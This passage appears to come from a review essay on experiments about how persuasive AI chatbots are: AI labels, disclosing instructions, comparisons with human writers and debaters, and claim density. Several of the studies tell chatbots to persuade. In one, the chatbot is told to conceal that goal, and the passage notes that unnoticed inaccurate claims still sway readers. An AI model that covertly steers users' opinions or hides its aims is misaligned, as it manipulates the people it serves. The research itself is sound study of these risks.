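Other experiments have measured people's attitudes before and after they read a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and named no author to the rest. The messages shifted support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. With the AI label, the shift was 1.04 points smaller than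 with the human label and 0.11 points larger than with no label. Chance could easily explain both differences, although the experiment could not rule out an effect of two or three points.

Nearly all participants believed the AI label. Among older people, it did reduce persuasion by about 3 points compared with the human label. But every message openly argued for one side, so readers could presumably see that it was meant to persuade them, whoever had written it.

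The same pattern appeared in conversation. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, then had GPT-4o argue against it. People's confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Introducing the program as an "expert" rather than an AI made no reliable difference. In the expert group, 45% clearly took the expert for a human and 21% suspected an AI, but allowing for this did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded people, not the machine's apparent impartiality.

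Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected a chatbot to be more persuasive when labelled as an AI, but the label made it less persuasive. Participants debated the chatbot about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points if they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points if they thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap. The comparison is a little less secure because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human.

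Lu and colleagues and Ballot and colleagues both found that people are more open to a source they consider neutral. Their findings differ on whether people see machines as more neutral than humans, perhaps because one study compared machines with a trainee social worker and the other with an advocacy group, which has a more obvious reason to take sides. The studies' topics and dates may also explain the difference. The effect of an AI label therefore seems to depend on whom people compare the AI with. The experiments on attitude change give little support to the idea that chatbots persuade *because* people think machines have no motives.

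Earlier research often found that people judged text more harshly when it was labeled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people rated identical arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds after reading it, so Gallegos and colleagues measured attitudes directly.

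### Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested both kinds of information in one experiment. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which an earlier study had found people relatively easy to persuade. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone. It was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. The third saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

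| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label added very little information, because 98 or 99% of every group realised they were talking to an AI anyway. Almost 30% of the group without a label even remembered seeing one. The instructions did contain new information, and people who read them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They did not become noticeably angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, so they had not simply lost interest. These results fit the persuasion knowledge model well.

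It is less clear which part of the disclosure worked. All participants knew the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy, so even the group without a label had a strong hint about its motive. Those who read the instructions also learned that somebody had told the chatbot to hide its goal, and people may object more to the hiding than to the goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested these elements only together.

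A warning can also reduce persuasion without revealing anything about a particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot that argued about politics, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they sometimes make honest mistakes, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. On average, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, while people's general trust in AI hardly changed.

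In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take. This gave no detectable extra protection, perhaps because a chatbot's side becomes obvious after a message or two. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

The 48% is an average of percentages from different topics and persuasion strategies. The average reduction was about 2 points, while people who saw no warning moved by about 8.4 points on average, so by this measure the reduction was only about a quarter. The warning helped on either calculation, but "one half" is best taken as a rough figure.

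Disclosing an interest does not always make an adviser less persuasive. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when participants knew that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. Perhaps knowing that an adviser has an interest is not enough if people cannot see what is wrong with the advice.

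### Disapproval and resistance

People can object to a chatbot without resisting what it tells them. In an earlier study, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The description said the campaign would use either a human or a chatbot, and that it wanted either to inform people or to persuade them. No conversations took place. The table shows how much each feature changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

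| Judgement | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | Chatbot instead of human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| It threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| It is acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| I would avoid such campaigns in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| I would take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

The chatbot made people think worse of the campaign, but it did not reliably make them less willing to take part. An intention to persuade made people feel their freedom was threatened much more than the use of a chatbot did. This may be why disclosing that intention reduces persuasion while an AI label doesn't. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no extra negative reaction in either country to a chatbot meant to persuade people, although they had predicted one. In the United Kingdom, the chatbot and the intention to persuade sometimes did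 less damage together than their separate effects would suggest.

### When there is no motive to disclose

Disclosure could protect people from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot because somebody had told it to persuade them. An honest notice about the date of the Marley museum would instead have to explain that the program produced 1987 because it was a likely continuation of the text, and that nobody wanted the reader to believe it. This explanation is true, but it sounds reassuring and might make readers less careful. A law requiring companies to disclose persuasive intent would not help with such errors, because nobody intended to persuade the reader.

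Companies could still disclose other things, such as an unintended slant. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, provide the best test of such a disclosure. They had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them of the view that most academic economists hold, without inventing evidence.

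Beforehand, one group read that the model's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed and that it "might inadvertently reflect" that side's views. This warning mentioned no motive, but people who read it changed their beliefs 23% less than a group that read nothing. Another group also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which do hint at a motive. They changed their beliefs 28% less than the group that read nothing. Both groups changed their beliefs less than people who read an even-handed warning saying that AI systems may be biased and are not a definitive source of truth.

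Readers can therefore become more guarded without suspecting anybody of wanting to persuade them. But it seems to help if the warning specifies the direction of the model's bias, though these warnings also described a slant towards political opponents, whom people already distrust. An error such as a wrong museum date has no slant to warn about. The warnings also made people less willing to give up misconceptions.

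A company could also tell users that it trained the model partly on whether people liked its answers. That would give them a reason to discount agreeable answers, even if nobody at the company had set out to flatter users. None of these experiments tested such a notice.

Companies could also publish accuracy figures, which people seem to notice. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, participants considered an automated fact-checker less biased when its stated accuracy was higher. They also considered a system described as 97% accurate and industry-leading less biased than one described only as 97% accurate, so promotional language may have influenced them too.

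Reminding readers that a source can be wrong looks less promising, because general warnings did not reliably weaken the illusory truth effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned honest mistakes but also manipulation, and their experiments cannot show which part made people more careful.

### Learning from errors

Someone who sees a source make mistakes doesn't need to know its motives to stop trusting it. People learn to doubt a weather forecast after it has been wrong a few times, even though they don't suspect the forecaster of misleading them on purpose.

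There is good evidence that people react to errors they can see. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed some participants a statistical algorithm's forecasts and how they turned out. Those participants became less willing to rely on the algorithm, even when it had forecast better than a person, which suggests they gave its mistakes too much weight.

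But they could compare each forecast with the outcome, which chatbot users often can't do. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions and gets nine wrong answers. If they notice three of the errors and assume the other answers are right, they will conclude that the chatbot is 97% accurate when it is actually 91% accurate. They will also notice errors most easily on subjects they know well, which they least need to ask about.

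Repeated contact without such feedback can even make people's judgement worse. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people classified faces as more sad or more happy while interacting with an AI system biased towards "sad". Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first round to 55.3% in the last. These participants believed the system was another person, so the result is weak evidence of how people learn to judge something they know is a chatbot.

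In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, an AI label weakened persuasion, which it had not done in an earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues. Ballot and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the public may already be growing more cautious, perhaps because of disappointing experiences with chatbots and critical news coverage. This is still a guess, because the two experiments covered different topics and neither followed the same people over time. If it is right, the caution did not help Ballot's participants, because the chatbot was arguing against a conspiracy theory and those who knew it was an AI kept more of their belief in the theory.

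## Written messages: model text against human text

The experiments on labels kept a message the same and changed what readers believed about its author. Other researchers instead give some people a text by a model and others a text by a person, usually without naming the author, and compare how far each group's opinions move. This tests the stronger claim in premise 4, that people believe model text more than equivalent human text. The result depends heavily on which human text the researchers choose.

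### What counts as equivalent

Suppose a town is about to vote on a smoking ban, and a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot's leaflet would change more minds than a person's. Both leaflets should argue for the same side. The researcher can also match them in several other ways, and each choice changes what the comparison measures.

| What the researcher matches | Question the comparison answers |
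|---|---|
| Topic and position only | Which leaflet persuades more, for whatever reason? |
| Length | Does the model do more with the same number of words? |
| Information | Does the model's wording persuade more when the facts are the same? |
| The writer's skill | Could the model replace this kind of writer? |
| The writer's effort | Which source persuades more for an hour's work, or for a dollar? |
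| Readers' belief about the author | Does the text itself persuade more, apart from its source's reputation? |

No experiment can match a model and a human writer in every respect at once. A model can write a leaflet in seconds, while a person can write very little in that time. Giving the person a month and some colleagues is a better test of what people can do, but it hides the model's main advantage, which is speed. If models persuade mainly by including more facts, giving both writers the same facts removes the effect. That suits a researcher studying fluency, but not one studying how chatbots influence their users, who get the facts and the fluency together.

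Some comparisons change the medium as well as the author. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbot conversations with a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for immigration. The chatbots had about one and a half times the video's effect, but participants who talked to them could answer back and probably spent longer on the subject, so the difference can't be attributed to the author alone.

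Crowd workers who do small online tasks for little or no pay make a weak comparison, because they have little reason to write carefully when a careless message earns them the same. A model that beats them may only have beaten people who weren't trying, whereas much of the human text that people read comes from journalists, campaigners or enthusiasts who had some reason to write it well. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, point out that crowdsourced messages can be of poor quality.

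Offering human writers a prize helps a little, because it gives them a reason to try, but it doesn't teach them to write campaign literature. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive message, an average of $2 each in one experiment with 50 writers. Another solution is to use several kinds of writer or speaker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did this for live conversation, with five classes of human persuader and a version of the AI limited to human message lengths and typing speeds.

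### The pooled evidence up to May 2025

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 7 studies that compared models directly with people, selected from 112 unique records in five databases. The studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 estimates of the difference in persuasiveness. The average difference was g = 0.02 in favor of the models (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), which was not statistically significant (p = .530).

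Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread), with a small correction for small samples. If support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 is half a point. A randomly chosen reader of a model's message would then be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of a person's message about 50.6% of the time. On this scale, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 points in favour of people to 2.3 points in favour of models.

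The 12 estimates disagreed a lot. The usual measure of such disagreement, I², was 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences between the experiments and the rest is chance. In its simplest form,

I² = (Q − df) / Q

where Q measures how widely the estimates scatter, given how precise each of them is, and df is the number of estimates minus one. If 12 experiments all measured the same true difference, Q would be around 11 and I² around zero. A Q of 46 would give 76%. I² doesn't show how large the differences are, because very precise experiments can reveal small ones. But it does mean that the average of 0.02 shouldn't be read as the result to expect from any particular comparison. Models probably did better than people in some of these experiments and worse in others.

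The average also mixes two kinds of experiment. Seven of the estimates come from single messages and five from conversations, which account for 9,719 of the 17,422 participants. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the format, the model or the subject explained the disagreement, and none did so reliably on its own. When analyzed together, the three seemed to explain 82% of the variation between studies, and models did much worse with single messages than in conversation. But that analysis estimated six numbers from 12 data points and implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the analysis may fit chance patterns in the data.

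The literature search ended on 22 May 2025, and all the models are now obsolete. Five of the seven single-message estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the other two from GPT-4. Two of the seven are based on people's ratings of how effective a vaccination message was, which are a poor substitute for measuring whether it changed their minds.

A newer estimate shows how much the average depends on which studies it includes. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that carries out meta-analyses and tried it on the same question. (Maier and Feuerriegel worked on both projects.) The system found 20 estimates in 8 studies and arrived at g = 0.143, with a confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.226. With a standard deviation of 25, that is a 3.6-point advantage for models, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

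Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two results as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance taken from earlier work on reanalysing data. That seems too generous when the original estimate was 0.02. The system's analysis detects a clear difference where the original detected none. But the higher figure isn't obviously the better one. The system wrongly included a study of which messages people preferred, and its instructions allowed comparisons with "non-LLM" control messages as well as with human ones. It also missed two of the original seven studies, one because it couldn't obtain the full text.

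### Policy messages, propaganda and stories

In late 2022, Bai and colleagues asked GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and people recruited online to write messages of about 200 words in favour of a policy. They measured readers' support for the policy before and after reading one of the messages. A control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. The table shows how much more support rose among message readers than in the control group, on a 0–100 scale.

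| Message | Smoking ban (1,203 people) | Assault weapons ban (2,016 people) |
|---|---|---|
| By a person | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |
| By the model | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| By the model, chosen by a person from five | 5.0 points | 2.4 points |

The differences between the model's messages and people's could easily be chance, but the experiment doesn't show that the two had exactly the same effect. For the smoking ban, the data are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point advantage for people to a 2.1-point advantage for the model, which is a wide range when a message moves readers by less than four points.

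The model's messages were longer than the human ones, averaging 237 words against 200, and read as more formal and analytical. Readers thought their authors were better informed, more logical and less angry. In the experiment on assault weapons, readers also noticed more storytelling in the human messages. About 94% of readers in each group of that experiment assumed that a human had written the text. The model's messages and the human ones may therefore have been similarly persuasive for different reasons, the model's because they seemed expert and the human ones because they drew on personal experience.

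Propaganda is useful here only as a comparison, because it provides real human texts published to persuade. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. For each article's topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with claims such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Agreement was 24.4% among people who had read nothing on the topic, 47.4% among those who had read the original articles, and 43.5% among those who had read GPT-3's.

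Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended claim. Without those, agreement rose to 45.6%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Goldstein and colleagues also report that GPT-3's articles overtook the originals, with 52.7% agreement, when a person improved the instructions and the researchers counted only the best of three articles on each topic. That figure is probably too high because they picked the best articles by how many respondents agreed after reading them. This favours articles that happened to get more agreeable respondents, and the human propagandists had only one article per topic.

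These originals were also an easy benchmark, since they contained typing and grammatical errors and only 52.4% of readers thought they were well written. But they were real, and the experiment shows that mediocre text can change minds. Most readers presumably knew little about the subjects, so, as with the museum date, they had few beliefs to compare the claims against.

Stories might suit human writers better, since readers noticed more storytelling in the human messages about assault weapons. "Can AI tell good stories?", a study in the meta-analysis, compared health stories of 200 to 500 words by GPT-4 and by people. One of its experiments measured 348 people's support for a policy, and the other measured what 386 people intended to do. Hölbling and colleagues list it among the studies in which models failed to outperform people. There are still too few studies to confirm their more general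 suggestion that models may do best where facts and logic matter most, and less well where a message depends on emotion or on sounding authentic.

### GPT-4 against political consultants

Hackenburg and colleagues compared messages written by GPT-4 with messages written by eight American political consultants. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, three for each side of three disputed issues, and the researchers asked GPT-4 to write about 187 words, the consultants' average. They also had GPT-4 write messages imitating the language and beliefs of a typical Republican or Democrat. In late 2023 they showed the messages to 4,955 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats. Messages that imitated the reader's own party did about 1.2 points better than GPT-4's ordinary ones when arguing for a statement and 1.3 points worse when arguing against one, but chance could explain both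 differences.

GPT-4 without role-playing was more persuasive than the consultants, by about 3 points when arguing for a statement and 2.4 points when arguing against one, though this advantage varied widely.

| Position argued | GPT-4's lead over the consultants (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response to pandemics | 6.3 points |
| American elections are rigged | 4.1 points |
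| Deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration | 3.4 points |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics | 1.5 points |
| American elections are not rigged | 0.9 points |
| Deportations are not a good solution to illegal immigration | −0.1 points |

GPT-4 led by an average of 4.6 points on the three positions associated with the American right and 0.8 points on the three associated with the left. All eight consultants were Democrats, and the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. The consultants' right-wing messages were as long as their left-wing ones, so they don't seem to have made less effort, but they may have been bad at arguing for things they didn't believe. The left-wing messages are the fairer test, and on those GPT-4 did about as well as the consultants.

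Even that test may understate what consultants can do. They normally write slogans, speeches or debate answers, often in teams and over weeks. The test also used only three messages per position, so one weak message could affect the result. However, most people never get a consultant's best work on a question they care about, and GPT-4 produced its messages immediately.

By the time of this experiment, readers had become more suspicious of what they read. When asked who had probably written the messages, 22% of those who read GPT-4's messages chose an AI language model, as did 25% of those who read only the consultants' messages. The readers couldn't tell the two apart, so a difference in perceived authorship is unlikely to explain GPT-4's lead.

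### Experiments published in 2026

Two newer studies used models from 2025, which are better than GPT-4 but well behind the current ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) compared appeals for cancer charities, written as social media posts of up to 280 characters. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Each participant saw six posts, without knowing which were GPT-4.5's, and divided a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

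In the experiment with 658 participants, the human writers were 16 students and graduates with training in behavioural science. GPT-4.5's posts received an average of 14.2% of the bonus, and the human posts received 12.7%. In the experiment with 642 participants, the human writers were 164 members of the public, and the writers of the ten most successful posts won $10 each. GPT-4.5's posts received 13.3%, and the human posts received 10.5%. The gap was larger against the untrained writers, which is consistent with the choice of writer making a difference, but different people judged the two sets of posts.

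The model's advantage is reliable but tiny, at less than a third of a cent per post. It also partly reflects competition between the appeals, because giving more of the ten cents to one post left less for the others. The experiments therefore don't show how much more people would give if every appeal came from a model. Caffier and colleagues also didn't include professional fundraisers.

In all of these experiments, the model was asked to persuade. A comparison in which nobody asked it to would be more useful for studying harm without intent, and *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes close to one. British adults wrote a paragraph explaining their opinion on a political question. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o then wrote another paragraph for them, based on a numerical rating of their opinion,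 their notes or their own paragraph, and they could edit the result. The instructions were only to write a paragraph on the participant's opinion, or to rewrite or improve the participant's own paragraph. Both versions expressed the same person's opinion, so they matched closely in topic and position.

In June 2026, 7,996 other people rated their agreement with political statements before and after reading one of these paragraphs. The AI-assisted versions moved their ratings 1.4 points further on a 0–100 scale than the writers' own versions did. The advantage was 2.9 points when the AI-assisted version gave readers a very different impression from the original, for example of how confident or well informed the writer was, but there was no detectable difference when the two gave much the same impression.

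This suggests that a model can make an argument more persuasive without anyone wanting it to. But readers also found the AI-assisted paragraphs far more informative, so the comparison didn't hold information equal. It also has some of the weakness of crowd work, since the writers were paid survey participants. The models changed readers' impressions most when a writer's own paragraph was poor, so part of the 2.9 points may reflect how bad some of the human paragraphs were. Even so, ordinary people's paragraphs about their own opinions are a reasonable benchmark for what people read on social media.

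### Does tailoring or dialogue add anything?

A single message, the same for everyone, may not show what models do best, since they can adapt to each reader and answer objections. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested whether this helps. They had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views on immigration, in an experiment with 1,862 Americans, and on what teachers should be allowed to bring into the classroom, in another with 1,819. There were four approaches:

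- one general message
- one message tailored to the reader's characteristics and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique borrowed from therapy, in which GPT-4 asked questions that encouraged people to find their own reasons for changing their minds

The general message, the tailored message and the argumentative conversation had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest, although Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the effects would increase in that order. The interview had no reliable effect on views about immigration. The approaches that worked moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points out of 100. The experiments could have detected differences between approaches of about 1.5 to 2 points, so any gain from tailoring or dialogue was probably smaller than that.

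The researchers checked that the main arguments were similar in all four conditions, so their result concerns the effects of tailoring and dialogue themselves. A longer conversation might still persuade more by adding new facts, and GPT-4 is an old model. Caffier and colleagues found mixed results on tailoring. In one of their two experiments, but not the other, posts written for a reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity raised more money than general ones. In both, posts tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than correctly tailored ones.

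General messages matter most for unintended harm. If they persuade about as well as tailored ones, a model can influence readers without any information about them. A plain summary that thousands of people read may influence each of them nearly as much as an answer written for one person.

### What parity means

The evidence on single messages is consistent with models being about as persuasive as ordinary human writers, with perhaps a small advantage for newer models. It only weakly supports the claim that people believe model text more than equivalent human text. But model text can matter without being more persuasive, because it costs almost nothing to produce.

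Language models can lower propagandists' costs. *Generative propaganda* describes how AI tools helped a state-backed disinformation site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. Goldstein and colleagues point out that cheap text also lets a campaign repeat one story in many wordings and frees money for fake accounts and websites.

The ease of generating text also matters when a chatbot is answering questions outside any campaign. It will write a paragraph for anyone who asks when Bob Marley's home became a museum, which hardly anybody would do for a stranger. Without the chatbot, the person might have read a web page or nothing at all, but would seldom have read an equivalent text by a human writer.

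Suppose 10,000 people have a question about an obscure subject, and that human-written pages about it are wrong 15% of the time and a chatbot is wrong 9% of the time. Suppose also that readers believe 70% of the false answers they see from either source, so the two are equally persuasive when they are wrong.

| Situation | People who get an answer | False answers | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
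| No chatbot, and most people give up looking | 2,000 | 300 | 210 |
| No chatbot, and everyone finds a page | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,050 |
| Everyone asks the chatbot | 10,000 | 900 | 630 |

If most people would otherwise have given up, the chatbot triples the number of false beliefs, even though it is more accurate than the pages and no more persuasive. It also gives correct answers to 9,100 people instead of 1,700, and many of them would think that well worth the extra errors. If everyone would otherwise have found a page, the chatbot cuts the number of false beliefs by 40%. An experiment that compares one model message with one human message cannot distinguish these situations, because it gives every participant something to read.

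## Persuasion in live conversation, and what explains it

Researchers who study how chatbots change people's opinions in conversation usually instruct the chatbot to persuade. Their experiments therefore measure how persuasive models can be when told to persuade, but not how often models sway people without such instructions. The experiments still help in judging unintended harm, because they can show which features of a conversation change people's minds, and a model's replies may have those features even when nobody has asked it to persuade.

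Most of the results are percentage-point differences in average agreement, on a 0–100 scale, between people who talked to a persuader and a comparison group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved British adults by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. Argyle and colleagues had found no such gain when the main arguments stayed the same, but in a free conversation the model can bring up new ones.

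### AI against trained persuaders

The pooled analysis of studies up to May 2025 found no average difference between models and people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is a much larger comparison, with newer models and far better human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it with a human or a model without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all instructed to persuade people by giving them information. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

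Some of the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, and others were the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues for everyone, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

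| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In the first two experiments, the most persuasive individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's average. The AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

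The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking to Claude, and donors gave larger amounts. The sums were tiny, so the experiment can't show whether people would set up a monthly payment as readily.

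These results apply to typed conversations between strangers. Debaters normally speak, and much canvassing happens face to face. The researchers also blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser with a file of prepared paragraphs might have done better. People may also be more persuasive with friends, patients or colleagues who already trust them.

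### Holding the AI to human length and speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second. Over a typical conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a debater wrote fewer than 300.

To try to close the gap, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. At 9.7 points, it was the highest of any human group, but the AI's was still 4.1 points higher.

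The researchers also slowed the AI down. They delayed its replies by about 92 seconds and asked it to write about 51 words. Models follow such a request only loosely, so every day the researchers recalculated the length to ask for:

ℓ = (E − p·M) / (1 − p)

E is the target for the final average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations completed. If a model has averaged 60 words after 40% of the conversations, it must average (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words, in the rest to finish at 51. The actual final average was 55.

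With these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the restricted one. Conversations with the restricted AI lasted as many turns as before, so its loss of persuasiveness didn't come from shorter conversations.

This is the most informative comparison in the study because it changes the AI but not its opponents. It suggests that the AI's lead over expert humans came from how much it could write in the time. It can't separate the effect of length from that of speed, since the researchers restricted both at once. A model may also write worse when it has to be brief, which would make the restriction look more important than it is.

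When the AI's and the humans' text was matched for length and speed, the AI did no better than well-prepared experts. For judging whether people believe model text more than *equivalent* human text, that result matters as much as the AI's advantage when the two weren't matched. But nobody slows chatbots down outside an experiment, and few people have a champion debater to talk to.

### Counting claims

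Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. "Rents rose by 9% last year" counts, but "renters deserve better" doesn't. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, though it should have been the better predictor if people had been moved only by what was true. The number of claims was also more closely linked to persuasion than the number of words. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they no longer found a reliable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

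Participants barely noticed when claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with their feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

The R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from 13 group averages, which hide most of the differences between individual conversations. The researchers also didn't assign the number of claims at random, and groups that made more claims differed in other ways, such as how much they wrote.

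The claim-density explanation also doesn't fit the tie with the debaters well. If the debaters' extra 1.6 claims were an increase of 54%, they went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or responded more directly to what the other person had just written. Adding claims appears to help, but other things matter too.

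In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le describe two experiments they ran in 2025 with 19,145 people in all, on the minimum wage and on university fees for illegal immigrants. Conversations with the four models in the first experiment raised the share of people supporting the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The models raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points. The researchers estimated from an earlier study that a video would have raised it by 5.9.

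They also compared the instruction to use facts and evidence, in the same words Hackenburg and colleagues had used, with a plain instruction to persuade. Overall, asking for facts and evidence made no difference. The table shows the increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, for the newer models in the second experiment.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|
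| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

GPT-5's persuasive effect fell by almost half when it was told to concentrate on facts. Another model then rated 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations with more sources and numbers didn't change people's minds more. Conversations with more calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, changed people's minds most, and those that rebutted the user most directly changed them least.

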